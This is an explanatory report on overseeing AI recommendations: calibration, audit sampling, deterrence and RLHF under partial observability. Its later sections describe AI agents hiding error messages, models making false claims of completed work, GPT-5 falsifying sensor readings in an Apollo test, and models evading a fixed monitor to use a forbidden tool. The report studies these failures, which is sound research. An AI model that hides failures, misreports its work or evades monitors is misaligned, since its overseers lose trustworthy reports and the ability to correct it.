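A condition called human-alignment rules out the problem. It requires that when human and AI confidence are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the event is at least as likely in the first group. Formally, P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, where h is the person's confidence and b the system's. The table's 50% column violates this condition because the share falls from 80% to 20% as the nurse's worry rises.

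Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is always optimal. This guarantee weakens gradually as alignment becomes less exact. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, some monotone policy comes within 2.5α of the best policy as long as reversals never exceed α, except in up to α/2 of the cases at each level of human confidence. With α at 2%, that monotone policy is at most five percentage points less accurate than the best one.

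Developers can produce alignment by calibrating the system separately at each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the nurse would first record her worry, and the monitor would then display the figure from the relevant cell. Where a highly worried nurse used to see 40%, 50% or 80%, she would now see 80%, 20% or 80%, respectively. She could then follow the figure and be right 80% of the time. The drawbacks are that she must commit to a level of worry before seeing the monitor's figure, and the hospital must collect enough outcomes to calibrate each level.

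Alignment also makes it easier to learn from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total value lost over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the right decision for every combination of human and AI confidence. With four human levels and ten AI levels, there are 40 combinations, and in the worst case regret grows at least as fast as √(40T). With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one threshold for each human level, such as "if my worry is medium, act when the monitor's confidence is above 60%". The paper gives a method whose regret then grows no faster than √(4T log T), however finely the system divides its confidence.

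They then tested this method and others on two datasets of real people's decisions, including the one with the city and census tasks. Methods that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't on every task except the census one, even though alignment was never perfect. It was enough to meet a weaker condition, that the event becomes more likely as the AI's confidence rises while the person's stays fixed. The learners were algorithms run on recorded human decisions, so the result concerns how hard the problem is, and people may learn more slowly.

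The theory also assumes that the learner sees the outcome whichever way she decides. A doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics before the laboratory culture comes back will see the result either way, but a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Similarly, an overseer who dismisses alerts that nobody follows up never finds out whether they were correct.

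### Choosing when to disclose, delegate or automate

An institution can also design around how its staff use confidence figures without first explaining their mistakes. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky show that a single curve, V(x), may be enough to do this. V(x) is the share of correct decisions people make when they see a calibrated probability of x. They call it a sufficient statistic because, under one assumption, a designer needs to know nothing else about how people think.

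The designer compares V(x) with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. The designer should delegate cases to people where V(x) is higher and automate them where it is lower. The shape of the V(x) curve determines how much to tell people. If it is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, people gain on average from more precise figures, so the designer should show the figures in full. If it curves downwards over some range, vaguer figures are better there. This could happen if a confident figure made people stop looking for themselves.

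To estimate the curve, the MIT and Purdue team recruited 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia material were true. Each participant saw 30 statements, each with a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had no internet access in this study. Participants could search the web. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, but when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. Participants relied too heavily on their own judgement, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

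The team used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies, and then tested them on new participants who made 80,000 judgements:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show people the AI's figure for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, show people only the average for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's figure | 73.5% | 72.3% |
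| People decide every case and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case and see only the overall average | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Showing the AI's confidence figure helped a good deal when people had to decide every case, and three confidence levels worked as well as an exact percentage. Once the cases where the AI was confident were automated, showing the figure for the remaining cases helped very little.

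These predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the figure is worded or whether "70%" describes one uniform group or a mixture of cases at 50% and 90%. The assumption is wrong when people and the AI find the same cases easy, which probably explains why participants without the AI's figures were more accurate than predicted in the last row. The error there was under two percentage points, but it could be much larger where human and AI information overlap more.

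Participants in this experiment could look things up, so the evidence was not hidden from them. When an overseer has only a calibrated figure, V(x) can't exceed the larger of x and 1 − x (the ceiling on blind review), so the rule never favours delegating a case on grounds of accuracy. A hospital might still want a person to be responsible for the decision.

### What a random sample reveals

Measuring V(x), testing calibration and scoring forecasts all require someone to establish what was true in a set of past cases. A spot-audit does this for a random sample. If a share e of recommendations is wrong and auditors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With 2% errors and 100 checks, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Raising it to 99% takes about 228 checks. Frequent errors take far fewer checks to find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI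 Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether research teams still understand their outputs, calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If one faulty sensor causes all of a month's errors, and auditors draw their 100 cases from a few wards, they may miss every error.

Finding an error takes fewer checks than measuring how common errors are. In the earlier example of 5 errors in 50 checks, the 95% confidence interval around the 10% estimate runs from about 3% to 22%. With 50 errors in 500 checks, it narrows to about 7% to 13%. Precision depends mainly on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of recommendations they cover, so a large hospital needs only slightly more checks than a small one.

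An audit that finds no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate but does not show that the rate is zero. At 95% confidence, the limit is the error rate e at which n checks would all be clean 5% of the time. Solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of roughly 3/n, though the true rate may be far lower. After 300 checks without an error, the auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After 30, it could still be nearly 10%. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

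The ceiling on the error rate depends on how reliably auditors catch errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. If auditors notice only half of the errors in the cases they check, 300 clean checks put the ceiling at about 2%.

Samples of this size easily miss rare but serious errors. Suppose a system makes 100,000 recommendations a year and ten of them are potentially fatal. A random audit of 300 has about a 3% chance of including any of the ten. For a 95% chance, auditors would have to check roughly a quarter of the year's output. An audit can therefore measure the overall error rate accurately while providing almost no information about the most serious errors.

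### Choosing which cases to check

Auditors can look for grave errors where they expect them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and a warning flag marks 1,000 recommendations that include 150 of the errors. Auditors will find two errors on average in a hundred random checks, and 15 in a hundred checks of flagged cases. But they can infer little about the other 9,000 cases from the 15% error rate among flagged ones. To estimate the overall rate, they have to check some cases from both groups and weight the results by the size of each group. With 50 checks in each, they will probably find no errors among the unflagged cases, but by the rule of three the error rate there could still be up to 6%, which accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty in the overall estimate.

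The safe-looking group can also hold most of the errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits labels that Qwen, a family of language models, gave to LinkedIn records. A pilot compared 350 labels with blind readings and found 62 misses, or records the model wrongly left unflagged, and 8 false positives. Adjusted for how the pilot sampled records, the estimated ratio was 22 misses to 1 false positive. Checking only flagged records would have found none of the misses, so the method directed the second wave of audits to unflagged records. For labels made with an extra rule about location, the ratio was 2.7 to 1, and the method split the second wave between both groups.

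Confidence-weighted sampling uses the system's stated confidence to choose which recommendations to audit. A hospital could check mostly low-confidence recommendations, which are the most likely to be wrong, or mostly high-confidence ones, where staff are least likely to notice an error. If the system is calibrated, checking low-confidence recommendations finds more errors per check. But if the audit results feed back into training, the sampling rule also changes the confidence the system reports. For example, if high-confidence recommendations are checked less, the system may come to report high confidence more often.

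*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyzes a similar case, in which a model reports how much each factor influenced its answer and auditors check factors in proportion to the reported importance. With one audit to allocate and reported weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the factors have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being checked. A model that reports zero for every factor avoids checks entirely. The paper proposes a minimum chance of audit for each factor, whatever the model reports. The same fix works for confidence figures. If every recommendation has some fixed chance of selection, auditors can spend the rest of their budget on suspicious cases and still estimate the overall error rate from cases whose selection the system could not influence.

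### Audits that deter

An audit can estimate an error rate in secret, long after the event, but it can improve conduct only if the audited party responds to the prospect of being checked. Suppose a vendor gains G by misreporting a result, auditors detect a misreport with probability p, and detection brings a penalty L. If the vendor keeps the gain even when caught, misreporting is unprofitable on average once pL exceeds G. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 90, the detection probability must be above about 11%. Since p is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognises the misreport, auditors who miss half of the misreports they check must audit twice as often as auditors who catch them all.

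*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) considers a case where detection also cancels the gain. The condition then becomes that p(G + L) must be at least G plus the extra cost of preparing an honest report. (The paper's final formula reverses the signs of the two reporting costs, but this condition follows from its stated payoffs.) In the same example, a 10% chance of detection is enough if honest and dishonest reports cost the same to produce. If the honest report costs 5 more, the required chance is 15%.

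This arithmetic applies to a language model even if the model doesn't fear a penalty. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "incentive" to mean only that training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In their game, one model answers questions and a second decides whether to audit the answers. Misleading answers become less likely when the gain from misleading is smaller than the audit probability times the difference in reward between a good answer and a caught bad one.

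The auditor in this game also responds to rewards, which can undo the effect of a harsher penalty. Suppose the gain from misleading is 1 and the difference in reward is 5, so that an audit rate of 20% leaves the first model indifferent. Suppose also that the auditor gains 4 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for wrongly accusing a good one, and loses a further 1 for every audit. The auditor is then indifferent when 60% of answers are good, so the game's equilibrium is a 20% audit rate with 60% good answers. If the developer doubles the difference in reward to 10, the equilibrium audit rate drops to 10%, but the share of good answers stays at 60%. When bad answers become rarer, the auditor expects to lose from each audit, so it audits less until misleading is worthwhile again. An institution can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when audits repeatedly find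 no bad answers.

The Princeton team's solution was to keep adjusting the rewards during training. They tested it on a small coding model that could write a program or decline, while a second model could challenge the program with a test. The share of tasks on which the first model submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, while three methods with fixed rewards ended at about 60%. On a separate benchmark, the trained model submitted fewer wrong programs but declined more often, and it solved fewer problems than one of the fixed-reward models. Each method had only one training run, and code is unusually easy to audit because anyone can run it.

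### Spot checks and peer comparison

When trusted checks are expensive, an institution might try to replace some of them by comparing several graders' reports. Economists use the term peer prediction for schemes that pay graders for reports that agree with, or help predict, those of their peers. Honest effort is an equilibrium because a grader who expects the others to read carefully does best by reading carefully too.

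Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show why rewarding graders for agreeing with each other is fragile. Students who grade essays can easily see how long each essay is or how many grammatical mistakes it has. If they all grade by length, they agree perfectly without reading anything. A scheme that uses only the reports, with no advance knowledge of how good and bad signals are distributed, can't distinguish this agreement from agreement that comes from reading the essays. For any such scheme, there are situations in which every grader is better off coordinating on an easily observed signal such as length.

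Comparing students' grades with a trusted grade breaks the agreement. In the simplest version, a teaching assistant also grades each essay with probability p. If the assistant grades it, the student's reward depends on matching that grade; otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. Suppose a match earns 10 points, a careful student matches 80% of the time and a careless one 50%, and reading carefully takes effort worth 1 point to the student. Care raises the expected reward by 3p, so it is worthwhile when p is above one third, whatever the other students do. The three researchers had used a system of this kind in a large class over three years.

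Peer comparison makes use of reports on the essays that the assistant doesn't grade. But Gao and colleagues prove that it doesn't reduce the number of trusted checks needed to make honest effort the best equilibrium for everyone, and may increase it. Under mild conditions, the result covers every scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the signals. If graders receive a fixed reward for the unchecked essays, the checks only have to outweigh the effort of reading. Peer comparison also rewards graders who agree because they all took the same shortcut, so the checks have to outweigh that reward too.

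The proof assumes that rewards are free to the institution, as grades and online points are, and that the chance of a check doesn't depend on what graders report. Under these assumptions, it applies to an overseer who has several AI systems grade the same hidden evidence and rewards them in training for agreeing. The systems may agree because of an answer's length or tone, and the overseer would do better to spend the budget on a few checks against the evidence than on more graders.

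### Evidence that someone can open later

Every audit in this theory depends on a person or an exact test that can later establish what was true. This requires less than showing the overseer the evidence at the time, but it still takes preparation. A hospital that deletes raw sensor readings after a day can't audit last month's alerts. A search company that stores only web addresses can't properly audit an answer, because the pages may have changed since the model read them.

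The stored evidence must also be the evidence that the system used. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes random spot-audits of research materials, along with a requirement that any later undisclosed change be detectable. Otherwise a team could alter its files after learning that the auditors had selected them. For a medical monitor or a search assistant, the equivalent would be a log that the vendor can't rewrite. Where a privacy promise forbids anyone to open the records, as with Apple's email summaries, auditors can check only the records of users who agree to share them, and the error rate they find may not hold for users who refuse.

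## Training on ratings from people who saw only part of the work

Audits depend on someone who can open the evidence later, but the people whose ratings train language models often never see it. For example, they may grade a finished task without seeing the commands the system ran. Lang and colleagues showed mathematically that in this situation RLHF rewards work that looks good to the rater, which may not be the work that is good.

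### What the rater sees and what training rewards

In their model, an AI system moves through a sequence of states, s, such as the full record of what each command did. The sequence's true value to the person, G(s), is the sum of the rewards for its states. The system sees every state, but the rater sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log file, and several different sequences can produce the same log.

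The rater reads the log and assigns a probability to each sequence that could have produced it. The rater then values the log at the average of G over those sequences, weighted by their probabilities. When the rater compares two logs, the probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the first log's value minus the second's and β measures how consistent the rater is. The rater therefore usually chooses the log that looks better, and does so more reliably as the difference grows. This is an optimistic model of human judgement, so problems could be worse in practice than it predicts.

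Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so the software treats a judgment of the log as a judgment of the whole sequence. With unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs(s), the log's value to the rater, instead of G(s). Further training then looks for the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs(π). The true average, J(π), is the average of G. If raters do see everything, J_obs and J differ at most by a constant, so maximizing J_obs also maximizes J.

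### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics chips. The rater sees only the log. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, and a working CUDA installation is worth 10. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent loses 5 points when the error is visible and, in the paper's experiments, 6 when it hides the error.

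Suppose the CUDA installation fails. If the error is visible, the rater values the log at 1 − 5 = −4. If the agent hides the error, the rater sees only that the drivers were installed. The agent may have stopped there, which would be worth 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, which would be worth −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. The hidden failure therefore looks 2 points better than the visible one, although it is really 1 point worse. With β at 1, the rater prefers the log with the hidden failure about 88% of the time.

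The table compares three policies under two sets of conditions. In the "likely" columns, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and a rater who sees a log that ends with the drivers puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. In the "unlikely" columns, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

| Policy | True value (likely) | Value to rater (likely) | True value (unlikely) | Value to rater (unlikely) |
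|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, leave errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success is likely, the agent should try CUDA and leave any errors visible, but training selects the policy that hides them. This can happen even if the rater is suspicious. If r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, hiding errors looks better to the rater than showing them whenever the rater puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% when r is 1.

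More suspicion does not always help. When the next installation is unlikely to succeed, the agent should stop after the drivers, but a suspicious rater who sees the short log thinks the agent is probably covering something up. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway, only to show that it isn't hiding an attempt.

In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a mathematics library. A successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent requests a long printout, which the user dislikes. With a 50% chance of success and the same small penalty for the printout, the agent should try installing NumPy without the printout. But if the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a log with no mention of NumPy means success, the agent earns the best rating by stopping after Python and never attempting NumPy. Below 30%, it earns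 the best rating by producing the printout.

All of this assumes that the rater doesn't adjust their beliefs to the agent's policy. A rater who knew that the agent always hid its failures would treat a short log as a failure, much as buyers in the disclosure game learn to take silence as a bad sign. Lang and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy judges it correctly on average, even when seeing only part of the work, but they consider this case unrealistic.

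### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The examples show two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better to the rater than a reference policy does, and the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the work less than under the reference policy, but the work itself is worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail. The adviser is better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

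For a single sequence, the overestimate is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and the underestimate is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages under a policy π, and let π* be a policy that is truly best. Then, relative to π*:

- π shows deceptive inflation if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π*) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π*).
- π shows overjustification if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π*) and J(π) < J(π*).

Their theorem applies when the state fully determines what the rater sees. If the policy that looks best to the rater isn't truly best, and the truly best policy looks worse, then the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

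The proof starts from the fact that, for every sequence, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging gives Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π), which is how much better the policy looks than it is. The policy that training selects looks better than π* but is worse, so this gap must be larger for it than for π*. The selected policy must therefore have a higher average overestimate than π*, a lower average underestimate, or both. A higher overestimate is deceptive inflation because the policy also looks better than π*, and a lower underestimate is overjustification because the policy is also worse than π*.

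The table shows both routes. Hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 when CUDA is likely to work, and the visible attempt reduces the average underestimate from 5.4 to 0 when CUDA is unlikely to work. Both failures can occur together, as in the NumPy example if the rater is 90% sure that silence means success.

These definitions don't require the system to intend to mislead anyone. The theorem doesn't show how often real training reaches such a policy, or how much harm results when it does. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates an inequality showing that the gap between appearance and reality must widen by at least as much as the true value lost. In the CUDA example, hiding errors loses 0.5 points of true value and widens the gap by 1.5.

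### When the software knows the rater's blind spots

Part of the problem is that the software wrongly assumes the rater sees everything. Lang and colleagues therefore asked what the software could learn from the ratings if it knew exactly what the rater believes on seeing each log. It could still learn only an average over the sequences that the rater can't tell apart, though that is sometimes enough.

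In the NumPy example, the only two sequences the rater confuses are the agent stopping after Python and the agent going on to install NumPy quietly. Suppose the rater gives the quiet installation a 10% chance, and the ratings imply that the log both sequences produce is worth 1.5. From logs that the rater reads correctly, the software can calculate that stopping after Python is worth 1. Since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5, it can then infer that the quiet installation's true value is 6, even though the rater never saw the installation clearly.

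In the CUDA example, no number of ratings can show how much each version of the agent's work is worth. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and both versions are actually worth 11. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, the ratings would be the same if the suppressed version were worth 21 and the other 1, because the average would still be 11. Software that inferred those values would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

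Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. The matrix Γ converts the rewards of individual states into the values of sequences, so im Γ contains the changes to sequence values that some set of state rewards could produce. The matrix B uses the rater's beliefs to convert the values of all sequences into the values of all logs, so ker B contains the changes to sequence values that leave the value of every log the same. The ambiguity is the set of changes that belong to both. If the only such change is zero, the ratings determine the true values up to a constant, and training has the right target.

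The researchers tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the examples. Standard RLHF chose a wrong policy every time, while software that took the rater's beliefs into account chose the best policy in three of the four. The theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA examples. The software failed in the one with a 50% chance of success, and the researchers attribute its correct result in the one with a 10% chance to luck. The theory can therefore explain only the two NumPy successes. The problems were tiny, with 28 pairs of sequences to compare, and no human or language model took part.

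Using the method in practice would require knowing what raters believe, but beliefs vary from person to person, and people don't hold beliefs about every line of a long record. However, Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, a slightly wrong account of the rater's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values. They also suggest mixing many cheap ratings from a partial view with a few expensive ones from a full view, similar to a spot audit.

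### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simple change for raters who understand everything they see but see too little. The reward model, which learns to predict ratings, should be trained only on what the rater saw. In standard RLHF it is trained on the full record, where an error hidden from the rater may be paired with a good rating, so it could learn that such errors are acceptable. If it is instead trained only on logs where errors are visible, it may judge a hidden error correctly when later given the full record, provided that what it learned from the logs generalizes to full records.

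Another approach changes when people give their ratings. A user who wrongly thinks CUDA is installed will find out when they try to use it. *RLHS* (2025) studies feedback given with this kind of hindsight, using simulated consequences. It distinguishes its problem from the one Lang and colleagues analyse. Their model assigns value to the interaction itself, while *RLHS* considers what the user does afterwards and how that turns out. Hindsight helps only when the hidden failure has consequences that the user notices.

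Li and colleagues instead gave a second model the full record. They trained small language models to answer questions with a search tool, and planted a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. In ordinary training, the reward depended only on the final result. The table shows how often each model used the forbidden tool.

| Model | Before training | Trained on results only | With a fixed monitor | With a monitor that also learns |
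|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |

The fixed monitor penalised suspected deception, but it often failed because the models found wording it missed, and training then reinforced that wording. The learning monitor had to support each accusation with a quotation from the record. A program checked that the quotation appeared in the record, and another model judged whether it supported the accusation. Without the program's check, the judging model approved about half of the monitor's bad claims, and use of the forbidden tool returned to nearly 100%.

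This is good evidence that rewarding only results can teach a model to take hidden shortcuts, but the evidence that it teaches models to lie about them is weaker. After training on results only, the models passed off forbidden answers as ordinary search results in 5% to 15% of cases, up from almost none. In a separate role-playing test, where models could admit or conceal a mistake or a hidden motive, the same kind of training raised the rate of deception in one model and lowered it in the other two.

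### False reports from trained models

Commercial language models sometimes report work they haven't done. The LessWrong forum post *Why is o1 so deceptive* discusses how OpenAI's o1 model made up links when it had no internet access, and suggests that training had rewarded plausible answers. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's later o3 model claimed to have run code that it had no way to run.

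OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests that come close to the software-installation example. OpenAI disabled a browsing tool or made it return errors, removed the image that a question was about, or set coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't overcome. It then measured how often the answer misrepresented what had happened:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
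| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

The broken-tool test fits the theory best, because the model receives the error message and the user doesn't. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, that models may learn to trick fallible graders during training because an answer that succeeds earns a high reward even if the model's reasoning shows uncertainty. To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks in training and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The theory would predict GPT-5's lower rates, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards.

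Such reports also occur outside tests. OpenAI used an automated monitor to read the written reasoning of o3 and GPT-5 in conversations representative of ordinary use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate validation set, about 81% of its flags were correct and it caught about 84% of the deceptive cases. Some of the flagged deceptions were minor.

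The problem occurs in models from more than one company. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested how 11 agents, including ones built on DeepSeek and Gemini models, handled broken tools, missing files and incomplete instructions. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without saying so, and several created a fake file. This behaviour is consistent with having learned to hide failures, but tests of finished models can't show what caused it.

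Several other causes are possible. Halstead and Westover studied o3-mini's claims to have carried out long calculations. They note that when a model's reasoning isn't visible, deliberate deception in such claims can be hard to distinguish from hallucination or sycophancy. They suggest that OpenAI's method of training models to reason about safety rules may be responsible, but they also list alternatives.

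Some false claims would earn no extra reward. For example, a user has no reason to prefer a model that says it spent a weekend reading documents when it took 36 seconds. A person given the same job might truthfully say this, so the model may be imitating human writing. Transluce raised another possibility, that o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model couldn't see the evidence either, and it may have made up a plausible story.

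Instructions can also produce false reports. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 falsified sensor readings. When its instructions contained a strongly worded goal, it typically reasoned that the goal overrode its usual honesty. With weaker wording, it sometimes invented excuses, including a "backup refrigerator" the task never mentioned. In this test o3 was almost always honest, although it did much worse than GPT-5 with broken tools. A general habit of hiding failures would not explain why the two models' ranking reversed between the tests.

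Newer models still need these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card (2026) repeats the measurements of deception and adds a behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Forkast, a news site, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol, another 2026 model, often played down or left out shortcuts in its summaries for users while calling them cheating in its own reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

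One remedy is to reward an honest report separately from the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version, in which a model learns to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article on the work, across five tests a version of GPT-5 trained this way hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. In another 11%, it confessed to a hallucination it had not produced. The method suits the case of the hidden error message, because the agent has a record of the failure, but it can't be expected to reveal mistakes the model doesn't recognise.

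## Laboratory experiments with alarms and sensor data

An alarm is about the simplest recommendation a machine can make. Software compares sensor readings with a threshold, and an operator has to act on the resulting signal, sometimes without being able to see the readings. Psychologists have studied this situation since at least the 1980s, so alarm research is the oldest direct test of how people treat advice based on evidence they cannot see. In a laboratory, researchers can set exactly how often the alarms are right, and they can show or hide the readings while keeping the rest of the task the same.

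Most real-world alarms have a low predictive value because designers would rather raise many false alarms than miss an emergency. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. Studies cited in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) found that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

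Even with machine learning, most alarms can be false. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) simulated a system that warns clinicians when a patient's symptoms are likely to get worse. With the threshold set so that a nausea alarm preceded one treatment in ten, 28.5% of those alarms were correct, about three times the base rate of 9.2%.

### Alarms without the readings

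In 2014 Manzey and colleagues published four experiments in which 256 students played the operator of a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed through a quality check, and an automatic system showed a green or a red light for each one. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also solving subtraction problems to order chemicals. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and a correct order earned 1.5. Part of the students' pay depended on their points.

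The alarm system always flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common bad containers were, from 5% to 81%, which moved the alarms' predictive value from 10% to 90%. Each student worked at one of five levels of predictive value (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%). The students did a practice round with feedback, and then the researchers told them exactly how often the system was right, which few real overseers know.

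The 56 students in the first experiment could not see any readings to check the alarms against, so their best policy was to follow every alarm if most were right and none if most were wrong. Of the 21 students whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 followed nearly all of them.

Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half of the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms. This is an extreme form of the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to disregard alarms after many false ones. Ignoring alarms was sensible under this experiment's scoring and left more time for ordering chemicals. Another three of the 35 followed almost every alarm.

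The remaining 16 students followed some alarms and ignored others, although they had no way to tell which were real. This resembles probability matching, in which people follow alarms about as often as the alarms are right, but these students followed somewhat more than that. On average they responded to 20% of alarms when 10% were right, 47% when 30% were right, and 66% when half were right. When 30% of alarms are right, someone who follows a random 47% of them decides correctly about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores them all. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students were reluctant to ignore alarms completely and settled on a compromise.

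When missing a fault is far worse than intervening needlessly, the researchers recommend that operators be required to follow every alarm, as airline pilots usually are with collision-avoidance warnings.

### When operators can open the readings

In the second experiment, 80 new students could cross-check any light by opening a heat image of the container. The image was always accurate, but the check took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't order chemicals.

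The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Cross-checking was the most common response to alarms at every level of alarm reliability except 90%, where students more often followed the alarm directly. Of the 32 students whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second round, and none ignored nearly all of them. The table compares the students' accuracy on alarms with the best accuracy anyone could expect without the readings.

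| Alarms that were right | Best possible accuracy without readings | Measured accuracy with readings available |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% |
| 30% | 70% | 95% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% |

Students made better decisions with less reliable alarms than with more reliable ones, because they checked the less reliable ones. When 90% of alarms were correct, students did slightly worse than they would have by following every alarm. Checking always led to the right decision, and following an alarm was wrong only one time in ten, so the shortfall must come from alarms that students didn't respond to.

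Checking also took time from the other task. Students whose alarms were right half of the time or less sent about 14 fewer orders per round than their counterparts in the first experiment, and so lost about 21 points. At a predictive value of 30%, a round contained about 14 real alarms. Catching one instead of ignoring it was worth 4 points, so checking could earn up to 58 points more than ignoring every alarm. At 10%, a round contained only about four real alarms, worth 16 points in total, so checking probably lost more points than it gained.

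These students seem to have treated the two kinds of error differently even though the penalties were equal. Those at 90% often accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container, while those at 10% rarely accepted the same risk of letting a bad one through. The chemical-plant story may have made a miss seem more dangerous. Another possible reason is that people generally find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following a system than one made by ignoring it.

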